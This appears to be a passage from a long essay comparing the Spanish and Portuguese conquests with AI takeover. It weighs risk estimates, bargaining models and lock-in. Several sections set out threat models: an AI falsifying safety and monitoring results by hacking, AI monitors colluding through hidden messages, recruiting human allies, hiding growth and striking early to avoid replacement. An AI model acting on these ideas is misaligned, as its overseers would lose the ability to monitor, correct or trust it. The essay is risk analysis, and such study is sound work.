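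The summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't mention the Aztecs, so the conquest of Mexico is probably not central to their argument. Their examples in the summary are evolution, chess engines and the harm people do to orangutans without hating them. A superintelligence that could defeat all of humanity would not need the kind of luck Cortés had. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a system about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would win. The conquests would be more relevant to that claim, but in the summary they base it on how fast AI systems can think and multiply.

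### What the allies could not know

Tlaxcala had no way to know in 1519 what a Spanish victory would mean, but anyone tempted to side with an AI system today can read what happened to Tlaxcala and to Manco Inca, who thought the Spaniards were restoring his family to power. This should make it harder for an AI system to find allies.

A general warning about betrayal might not make allies much harder for an AI system to find, because it doesn't identify the particular partner who will betray you. Patel's example was Lyndon Johnson, who for decades persuaded conservative and racist Southern politicians that he was on their side. Although they were experienced and knew that politicians lie, they promoted him, and as president he did the opposite of what they had expected. An AI system could also hide behind a human organisation, so that its allies never learned that they were helping it.

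The historical record might even encourage some people to side with an AI. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum essay on how weaker societies have dealt with stronger ones, says that the Tlaxcalans were rewarded for allying with the Spaniards with exemption from some tribute and the right to keep their own names and bear arms. The essay leaves open whether everyone could have gained by allying early or Tlaxcala gained only at its neighbours' expense. In the comments, a reader thought that a quick alliance was clearly the best policy, since the Spaniards were legalistic and did not intend genocide. The reply was that the Mexica could hardly have known this, especially as Cortés was acting without his king's permission.

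If people come to believe that an AI system will win, the same reasoning could lead them to join it early for better terms. In the coalition model, a few people joining early can lead many others to join.

### Ruling through people who stay in office

Kokotajlo writes that Cortés governed Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor, but this is doubtful. Pizarro's eight months of control through Atahualpa are a better precedent for AI advisers that become the real rulers.

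Shulman describes how this might happen without anyone noticing. Developers use software to train, test and monitor an AI system, so a system that could hack the computers it ran on, or plant weaknesses in software it helped to write, could falsify the results. Its owners would believe that their safety work was succeeding and keep building the data centres and robots it needed. Shulman thinks humanity could lose at this stage, well before any robot disobeyed an order.

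Atahualpa's subjects knew he was a prisoner, and his generals began fighting when the Spaniards killed him. The people in Shulman's scenario would have no such signal, so the scenario is worse than Cajamarca in that respect. But seizing a head of state would achieve much less now than it did in 1532, because most modern states have rules about who takes over, and the Inca had none that everyone accepted. An AI system would gain more by controlling software that many institutions share. The conquest of Peru offers little evidence about whether it could, because that depends on computer security.

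### Stronger successors

All three Iberian commanders gained from claiming that a powerful kingdom supported them. In 1521, towns around Lake Texcoco seem to have changed sides partly because ships kept arriving. An AI system could similarly claim that stronger systems would follow it, and it would have better evidence than the commanders did, since AI models have improved quickly for years. People might prefer to befriend the present system before a stronger one arrived.

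The Mexica could not stop ships from leaving Cuba, but governments can stop companies from training new models. A new model also might not help an older one. Narváez came to Mexico to arrest Cortés. Similarly, a new model could have different aims from the older one, or its developers could use it to search for older models that had escaped.

Waiting is dangerous for an AI system that expects to be replaced. Shulman suggested in Patel's interview that some systems might act early for this reason. Another writer on AI risk developed the idea in 2024 by comparing AI systems to Cortés, who struck early because he wanted to conquer Mexico before another European could, although Spain would have been stronger if it had waited. Rival groups of AI systems might likewise hurry to seize data centres from one another, and so start a war with humans before they were ready to win it. Humans might well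 defeat this first attempt. A weak attacker would also have more use for human allies, and more reason to terrorise people into submission, as Cortés may have done at Cholula.

Defeating the first Spaniards often gained people only a few years, because more could come from a place they couldn't reach. People who defeated an AI system would control the factories and data centres needed to build the next one. That control would give them an advantage the Mexica lacked, though they would have to agree on how to use it.

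### Learning a strange country

Cortés learned Mexico's politics on the march, through two interpreters. The AI system in Kokotajlo's essay starts with even less information. Today's language models start with far more, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. This training gives them more information about human laws, computers and quarrels than Cortés ever had about Nahua society.

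Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards benefited from their experience of invading unfamiliar societies as well as from their technology. No AI system has practised taking over a country. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this lack of experience, but the conquests cannot support that guess, since by his own account the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they fought.

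Developers can also put an AI system through thousands of staged situations to see what it does when it seems to have a chance to cheat. The Mexica had no such opportunity to test the Spanish, and Moctezuma's painters could only record how many men and horses had landed.

### Rivals who divide the prize

The Spaniards fought one another in Peru for years and still kept the country. Spain and Portugal were rivals, yet in 1494 they agreed to divide the lands on either side of a line through the Atlantic without consulting the inhabitants. In a forum comment on AI, one commenter imagines an indigenous leader who was badly mistaken in expecting European treaties and the European balance of power to protect his people too. The commenter predicts that AI systems built by competing companies, perhaps with orders to compete, could likewise reach agreements that left humans out.

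This matters because some safety plans use one AI system to watch another. Shulman notes that such a plan fails if both systems would gain from a takeover and can coordinate. He thinks it would be hard to stop them from communicating, because they could hide messages in web pages or scientific papers written for other purposes.

However, rivalry among Europeans sometimes helped the locals. Persia recovered Hormuz because the English carried its troops there in return for trade. Humans could exploit a split between AI systems in the same way, provided that at least one system preferred a deal with humans to one with its rivals.

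### Computers that other people own

The most serious objection to the comparison is that an AI system begins under the control of the people it would have to overthrow. Shulman gives this objection great weight and calls the position of AI rebels "astonishingly difficult".

His reason is how developers train AI systems. In gradient descent, the usual method, a program makes many small changes to a model's internal numbers, each chosen to improve its score on some task. Suppose a system that secretly meant to rebel had to write a plan for suppressing robot rebellions. Training would push it to write a plan that human judges rated highly, and to reveal evidence of its own plot if that earned a better rating. No human conspirators have ever faced that kind of pressure. The governor of Cuba, who tried to recall Cortés before the fleet sailed, had no way to adjust Cortés's motives.

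Large AI systems are also hard to hide. Shulman estimated in 2023 that the leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. An 80-terabyte model would therefore need between 500 and 1,000 chips just to hold it, and server farms that large are easy to find. Developers can distil many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one, which could be easier to hide. Shulman still expects the early stages of a takeover to be the riskiest for the AI system, so he thinks it would try to keep its plans secret.

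On the other side, he points out that computer security is much worse than physical security, and that a clever system running on computers is well placed to exploit this. Overall, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%. These figures are judgements, not calculations from any historical frequency.

Being someone's property doesn't rule out taking over. The Mamluk sultanate, which fought the Portuguese at Chaul and Diu, was founded by slave soldiers who overthrew Egypt's ruling dynasty in 1250. Their masters had armed and trained them because they were useful. These soldiers are a closer precedent than Cortés for an AI system that starts inside the institutions it later seizes. But their masters couldn't inspect their minds or retrain them, so even this comparison may understate how hard a takeover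 would be for an AI system.

### Soldiers that can be copied

Copying makes the AI case stronger than the historical one. Cortés landed with about 500 men and 16 horses, and could replace his losses only when a ship arrived. AI Frontiers notes that raising an adult takes about twenty years, while an AI system could make many copies of itself almost at once, all working towards the same goal around the clock. Copies should also desert less often than human subordinates. Albuquerque lost Hormuz in 1508 because several of his captains left to capture ships.

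Copying could also weaken deterrence, because a threat to destroy a system matters less if other copies will carry on with its aims. Shulman argues that training constantly creates and discards copies, so it is unlikely to produce a system that cares much about the survival of any one of them. Such a system might accept a war that destroyed most of its copies along with its enemies, if a few survived with the means to rebuild an industrial economy. He adds that those means don't exist, because making computer chips requires global supply chains. An AI system would have to replace them with something far more compact before it could take such a risk.

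Patel also suggested that a colonial power usually wants people alive because much of a territory's value comes from their labour, whereas an AI system with enough robots might have no use for human workers. The Spaniards depended on indigenous labour and tribute, even as epidemics and overwork killed the people who supplied them.

Copies of an AI system have weaknesses. They need chips, which are scarce and belong to people. They also share faults, so a test that reveals a fault in one copy could reveal it in all of them, whereas catching one disloyal soldier reveals little about the rest of an army.

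### How much good is a warning?

Moctezuma did not know who the Spaniards were, how many would follow or which government they served, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. Better information should help, but *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* finds it surprisingly hard to say what he should have done, even with five centuries of hindsight. Killing Cortés at once might have gained time, but it might also have brought a worse invasion. If he had fought hard and then offered peace, the Spaniards might have respected him or retaliated.

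The essay also compares the Māori of New Zealand with the Aboriginal peoples of Australia, where the British had settled about fifty years earlier. The Māori quickly acquired guns through trade, built sophisticated fortifications and had chiefs with whom the British could negotiate. Many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which preserved some of their rights to land, though the English version took away more of their sovereignty than the Māori version. The Māori still lost most of their land. The British, by contrast, treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody.

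The essay concludes from this that a weaker society does better if it learns about the newcomers, adopts their technology, stays united and makes clear that a fight would bring them heavy losses. This is sensible advice, and the Mapuche's long resistance supports most of it. However, the comparison is a layperson's, and attitudes in Britain had changed in those fifty years. British campaigners were embarrassed by what had happened in Australia, so the Māori may have been treated better partly because they were colonised later.

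Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, take a more optimistic view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that people will learn to control AI by making mistakes while it is still weak. Matthew Barnett is the critic who had argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox five years earlier. Much of what the three say applies to the conquests, though they don't mention them.

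Barnett and colleagues object to Yudkowsky and Soares's use of parables and analogies, such as comparing AI training to evolution, and want evidence from real AI systems instead. They say that millions of people use such systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They also criticise the idea of a sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to do harm and a time when nobody can stop it. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same range, and that people will be able to notice and correct problems, as they have with cars and aircraft.

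It is fair to ask Kokotajlo for evidence too. The conquests are real evidence about what people with certain advantages have done, but they can't show that an AI system will want to conquer anything. At most, they are evidence about what would happen if one wanted to.

The argument about the middle range is weaker. Kokotajlo's main point is that an actor in that range can sometimes win, and even a company has done so. The East India Company had soldiers, which Microsoft doesn't, but it was far too weak to conquer India when it began. Its army later won at Plassey, and in 1765 the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

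The Mexica also had a chance to learn from experience, but they lost their capital only fourteen months after driving Cortés out in June 1520. The Mapuche had decades to learn, and they won. How much people learn from early AI failures will depend on whether the failures are visible and how long people have before the next attempt. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible risks are behaviours that existing systems already show, such as flattering users and cheating on tasks. People can correct such behaviour once they notice it, but not if a system learns to hide it.

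### Why would an AI system fight when it could bargain?

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One of his premises is that taking power from humans would be useful for a great many goals, so an AI system with almost any goals different from ours would try it. A reader objected that agents with different goals usually trade. War destroys things, so both sides can normally do better by agreeing in advance on a division that reflects who would have won.

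The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard form of this argument in 1995. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. Suppose an AI system would win a war with probability *p*, at a cost of *a* to itself and *h* to humans. It can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and humans can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. A settlement that gives the AI system a share *x* is better than war for both sides whenever

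*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*.

As long as fighting causes any losses, some share lies in this range. If *p* is 0.9 and each side's losses from fighting are 0.05, the range runs from 0.85 to 0.95. The result doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong or to care about each other. The reader who objected to Dung's premise stressed this because people often assume that a large gap in power or values makes war inevitable.

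One well-known exception to the model is that the sides may disagree about who would win. Another reader supposed that the AI system thought it would win with 99% probability while humans gave themselves an even chance. With the costs above, the AI system would insist on at least 0.94 and humans would concede at most 0.55, so they would fight. A deal would be possible only if the costs of war totaled at least 0.49. The first reader replied that humans are already irrational, yet most of them are not at war at any given time. That is true, but states can judge their chances from a long record of wars with other states, and nobody has any experience of a war with an AI system.

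The more serious exception is that one side may not be able to trust the other to keep the bargain. Suppose the AI system would have a 0.2 probability of winning today but 0.9 next year. Humans could get about 0.75 by fighting now. If they make peace and the system demands new terms next year, they can count on only about 0.05. A promise from the system not to use its future strength would solve the problem only if humans had some reason to believe it. The Spaniards broke their bargain with Atahualpa, killing him after he had filled a room with gold in exchange for his freedom.

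Knowing this, the AI system would have a reason to hide how fast it was growing. But if a system expects its developers to retrain or replace it, its own position is weakening, and it may prefer to fight while it can.

The peaceful option was worth little to Cortés because he needed a conquest to win a pardon. An AI system would be in a similar position if people would shut it down as soon as they discovered its aims. This suggests that developers might reduce the risk by offering such a system something better than deletion if it admits its aims.

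Spain did make deals, even with peoples it had failed to conquer. It bought off the Chichimeca bands and negotiated with the Mapuche. The bargaining argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a difference in goals must lead to war, but a much weaker reason to expect humans to stay in control. In the first example above, humans avoid a war by giving up at least 85% of everything. If they no longer decided their own future afterwards, that would be a peaceful takeover.

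### What the argument does to a risk estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's report estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He bases the estimate on six premises and gives the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% |
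| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This scales to the disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

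The conquests mainly bear on the fifth premise, the one Kokotajlo thought too low. With the others unchanged, the total moves like this:

| Chance that power-seeking scales to disempowerment | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 60% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Even if every such attempt were certain to succeed, the total would be only two and a half times Carlsmith's. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people will build misaligned systems that seek power, and Cortés's conquest is not evidence about that.

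The premises affect one another. A system that thinks it could take over has more reason to try, so a reader who finds the conquests convincing might also raise the probability of the fourth premise. Raising it to 80%, and the fifth to 60%, gives an overall probability of 9.5%. But Carlsmith's fifth premise applies only after AI systems have done at least a trillion dollars' worth of damage, when everyone would know they had an enemy. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, and Pizarro met Atahualpa under the pretence of a friendly visit. The better comparison for this premise is how the Spaniards fared after they lost the advantage of surprise, when their results were much more mixed.

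Shulman's estimate of one in four or five is higher than anything in the table, though he was estimating the chance of a forcible takeover over an unstated period. Carlsmith could not reach Shulman's figure by raising only his probability for the premise about disempowerment. He would also have to think it more likely that people will build dangerous systems.

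## Would an AI takeover last as colonial rule did?

Carlsmith gives a 95% chance to his last premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. That estimate is reasonable if people could never regain power, but much less so if they could. Spain held Mexico for three centuries with officials who were no cleverer than the people they ruled, so perhaps an AI system would not need to be superintelligent to rule permanently.

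### The window for resistance

One of Kokotajlo's readers thought "conquerors" was the wrong word for Cortés and Pizarro, because they had brought down two young and unpopular empires with local help, and most people in the Americas came under effective Spanish control only much later. Kokotajlo replied that the delay didn't matter, because the point of no return can come a century before the invaders control everyone.

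He asked the reader to imagine somebody in the Americas in 1492 who hears of strangers from across the sea. He thought the invasion was too fast for people to study the newcomers, copy their weapons and settle their own quarrels.

With AI, Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come even before the world economy first doubles within four years.

Such a point is hard to date because different people lose their chance at different times. The philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key features of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) avoid this definition because it requires first deciding whose options count. They call a feature of the long-term future locked in once the range of likely outcomes has become much narrower, as judged by an observer who has watched millions of civilisations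 like ours.

If we could rerun the conquest of Mexico a million times from each date in the war, we could count how many reruns ended with the Spaniards gone. The later the starting date, the smaller that number should be. The point of no return is the period when it falls steeply, which may last longer than a day.

### When the window closed in Mexico and Peru

The Mexica's prospects fell most steeply between July 1520 and the spring of 1521. In July they had just driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, and he would probably have been defeated if Tlaxcala had decided against him. By spring they had lost a king to smallpox, Texcoco had changed sides, and Cortés was about to launch his ships on the lake.

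Tlaxcala and Texcoco, which had sided with the Spaniards, had much longer to turn against them. In August 1521 their warriors could have killed the roughly one thousand Spaniards who were with them in the ruins of Tenochtitlan. To keep Spain out, they would also have had to agree on who ruled afterwards and fight off the next fleet. They probably could have done this until well into the 1520s, and perhaps until the epidemic of 1545. But they had little reason to try while the Spaniards were still useful to them, and by the time Spanish demands had grown heavy, they had lost much of their population. People who side with an AI system could also wait too long to turn against it, because their own position would look safe for longer than anyone else's.

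If Townsend is right that another expedition would always have followed, it may already have been too late to keep Europeans out altogether when Cortés landed. Kokotajlo's question about 1492 concerns the period when that was still possible. Defeating Cortés would have given the Mexica more time to prepare, and the Mapuche used such time well.

In Peru, the evidence suggests that expelling the Spaniards became unlikely in the spring of 1537, when Manco Inca gave up the siege of Cuzco. It seems to have remained possible, since Túpac Amaru II surrounded the same city in 1780 and probably had a small chance of ending Spanish rule. Spain's position was still vulnerable then, because the army that beat him was mostly Andean and Spain lost Peru only 44 years later.

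Kokotajlo also raised the possibility that the Spaniards stayed because too few people wanted them gone. This was partly true in 1780, when most of Cuzco's Inca nobles defended the Crown, which protected their titles. But people who could remove a ruler and don't want to can change their minds. Likewise, people who keep an AI system running because they find it useful have not passed a point of no return if they could still switch it off.

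### Two readings of the record

One reason to think an AI takeover would be permanent is that no Mexica or Inca state has returned in five centuries. When Spain lost its mainland colonies, power went mostly to descendants of its settlers, and Portugal lost several ports to European rivals. Similarly, an AI ruler might fall to another AI system without humans having any part in the outcome.

However, all of these empires ended. Several million people still speak Quechua, and more than a million speak Nahuatl. Some villages kept communal land and used their colonial titles to defend it. The Mapuche stayed outside Spanish control throughout Spain's rule of Chile.

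Asia and the Americas also differed in who replaced the colonial rulers. Oman captured Muscat and Mombasa from Portugal, and India took Goa, because large Asian societies had survived outside Portuguese control. In the Americas, the conquest and the epidemics left no native state of comparable strength. An AI takeover of the whole world would leave no society outside AI control, so the American outcome is the closer precedent in this respect.

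The two readings also concern different losses. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. He writes about humanity as a whole, but his terms also apply to a conquered people.

| Form of disempowerment | Under Spanish rule | After independence |
|---|---|---|
| Domination: others hold illegitimate power over you | Tribute, forced sales and the labour draft for the mines | The draft ended, but Peru collected tribute until 1854 |
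| Incapacitation: you cannot build a decent daily life | Overwork and loss of land, though some villages won in court | Many villages lost communal land |
| Disenfranchisement: you have no influence over where society is going | Native councils ran towns, but not the colony | Mostly creoles governed |

Tlaxcala's nobles kept comfortable lives under Spain but had little influence over what New Spain became. Disenfranchisement outlasted the empire, and people who write about AI takeover usually have this loss in mind.

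### Does AI power entail human disempowerment?

Bales thinks AI systems can gain one kind of power without humans losing power. This is "power to", the ability to achieve things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. "Power over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if it is illegitimate, the people subject to it are disempowered by definition.

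Dung's premise is that power is useful for a great many goals. Power here means the ability to achieve things rather than control over people, so the premise doesn't establish by itself that people would lose anything. Bales describes two ways they could. An AI system might seek power over people because it could use their labour or because they might shut it down. It might also take resources that people need.

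Both dangers are greater if the system's goals have no limit in time or scale. Bales contrasts a trading system that tries to make as much money as possible forever with one that only has to give advice on a single trade within the next minute. The second system would gain little from controlling the planet.

The motive to control people also depends on how capable the AI system is. A system that is too weak can't control them, and one that is strong enough gains nothing from their work and has no reason to fear their anger. Bales calls the range between these the "Goldilocks zone". The Spaniards stayed in this zone throughout their rule, since they still needed Andean miners in 1800. An improving AI system might pass through it quickly, and Bales suggests that human disempowerment could then be temporary, especially if the system had modest goals.

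I would not put much hope in an AI takeover being temporary. Even if it were, the system might leave people alone only after taking most of the land and energy. It could take these resources whether or not humans were useful or threatening. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep a flourishing Earth, perhaps because they have weapons that deter an attack, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Daily life on Earth could be good, but humans would have no influence over most of civilisation. Bales considers the evidence for the extreme scenarios speculative and the question unsettled.

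### Subjects whom the ruler no longer needs

Several things that made Spanish rule last could also keep an AI system in power. Spain governed through local lords who kept their posts, and an AI system could govern through ministers and managers who rely on its advice. Spain's settlers multiplied while the native population fell, and AI systems could multiply much faster if they had enough chips. Spain controlled information only loosely, since letters took months and villages kept their own records. AI systems that selected the news and monitored communications could do far more than Spain could to stop a revolt before it spread.

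Spain depended on the peoples it conquered in a way that an AI might not. It needed their labour and tribute, which gave them some leverage, as the pardons for village rioters show. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that modern governments and economies also serve people largely because they need them, and that AI could end this need without rebelling.

Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will follow orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, every government could come to resemble these states.

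The obvious remedies could create new dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and companies that profit from AI to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", though one of their historical comparisons is milder. Many Indigenous artists in North America today have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors had, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues use this to illustrate relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people might be unable to secure food or shelter.

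Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and collective resistance. He argues that their feedback loops always make matters worse, whereas people also react against new technologies. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Expectations about AI could likewise provoke political upheaval before the technology arrives, and the course of events could branch or reverse.

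Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice the danger and organise against it, because economic pressure would also affect politics and culture. Jedlička is right that they say much more about this pressure than about the opposition it might provoke. Colonial history gives both sides some support. Village riots in Mexico never threatened Spanish rule, but the Mapuche and the Chichimeca forced Spain to change its policy because they could keep fighting over a large area. To succeed, resistance to AI would probably have to spread widely while people still had jobs, votes or armies they could use to exert pressure.

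### Dead kings, slow ships and creoles

Lock-in used to be a weak part of the case that AI could decide the long-term future. Holden Karnofsky acknowledged this in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later argued in detail that AI could make an institution stable for millions of years, and that AI able to do any job as well and as cheaply as a human would be enough, even without superintelligence.

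They argue that AI could remove the usual reasons why states fall. One of these is foreign intervention, and their examples of it include the Aztec Empire. The table applies the argument to the Spanish and Portuguese empires.

| Cause of decline | Iberian example | Could an AI ruler avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | The crisis after Napoleon removed the king in 1808 | Probably, since it would not age and could keep copies |
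| Distance | Orders took months to cross the ocean | Yes on Earth |
| Diverging settlers | Creoles who wanted to govern themselves | Only if its copies kept the same aims |
| Revolt | Túpac Amaru II | Probably, if loyal AI systems did the policing |
| Outside rivals | The Dutch in Malacca, India in Goa | Only if it had no serious rival |

Immortality may do less to prolong a ruler's power than expected. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Even a disputed succession was not always dangerous, though. Spain's American empire stayed largely quiet when its king died childless in 1700 and Europe fought over his throne.

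The creoles are a harder problem for an AI ruler. Spain tried to keep its top officials loyal by choosing mostly men born in Spain, moving them on after a few years and investigating them when they left. An AI institution could go much further by restoring a system to an earlier, tested state, having less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more, and letting many copies vote on difficult decisions.

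These precautions would be needed because perfect copying does not guarantee stable aims. Error correction can preserve stored data almost indefinitely, but an AI system has to learn to act well, and learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate this drift, but they are less confident of this than of their claims about storing information and defending a dominant institution.

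To defend itself, an institution would need to watch anyone who might build a dangerous weapon or a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of one AI guard for every person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. At that price, guarding eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. The chips available could have run only a few million guards. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper, and doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone constantly.

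A larger gap between their argument and an AI takeover is that they assume an institution that already dominates the world and can build AI systems that reliably share its goals. They explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AI had taken over. An AI system that seized power would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a more capable successor. It could avoid this by copying itself unchanged, but then a rival that kept improving might overtake it. Permanent rule therefore seems much more plausible for a system without rivals than for one with competitors.

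### Three centuries and a million years

*What is lock-in?* surveys definitions of the term, including one by Jess Riedel, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*. He defines values as locked in when a single AI authority stands above everyone else and its values never change. Spain was never close to this, since it always had rivals and its policies changed from one reign to the next.

A simple calculation shows how little three centuries say about a million years. Suppose a regime has the same chance *h* of ending in any year. Its chance of surviving *T* years is

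(1 − *h*)^*T*.

If the regime has an even chance of lasting 300 years, *h*, its annual risk of ending, is about 0.23%. At that rate, it has about a 10% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.1% chance of lasting 3,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk more than 3,000 times lower. Colonial history contains no example of such a regime. Anyone who argues that AI rule would be permanent has to explain why the annual risk would fall that far.

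The number of years colonial rule lasted may also be a poor guide to how long an AI regime would last. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up technological and political change, so an AI regime might face as many crises in a few years as Spain did in a century. If so, lasting 300 years would be harder for it than it was for Spain.

Still, a regime can do permanent harm even if it eventually ends. Spanish rule lasted three hundred years, or about twelve generations, most of whom would have known nothing else. Its end did not bring back the people who had died or restore the states the Spanish had destroyed.

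A temporary AI regime could also use its time to become more secure. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution stable enough to last a few decades could use them to prepare for the next few centuries. In the calculation above, *h* would then fall each year instead of staying constant, and the regime might never end. Spain had no comparable way to reduce its risk. When it tightened control and raised taxes in the eighteenth century, it provoked revolts in Peru and New Granada.
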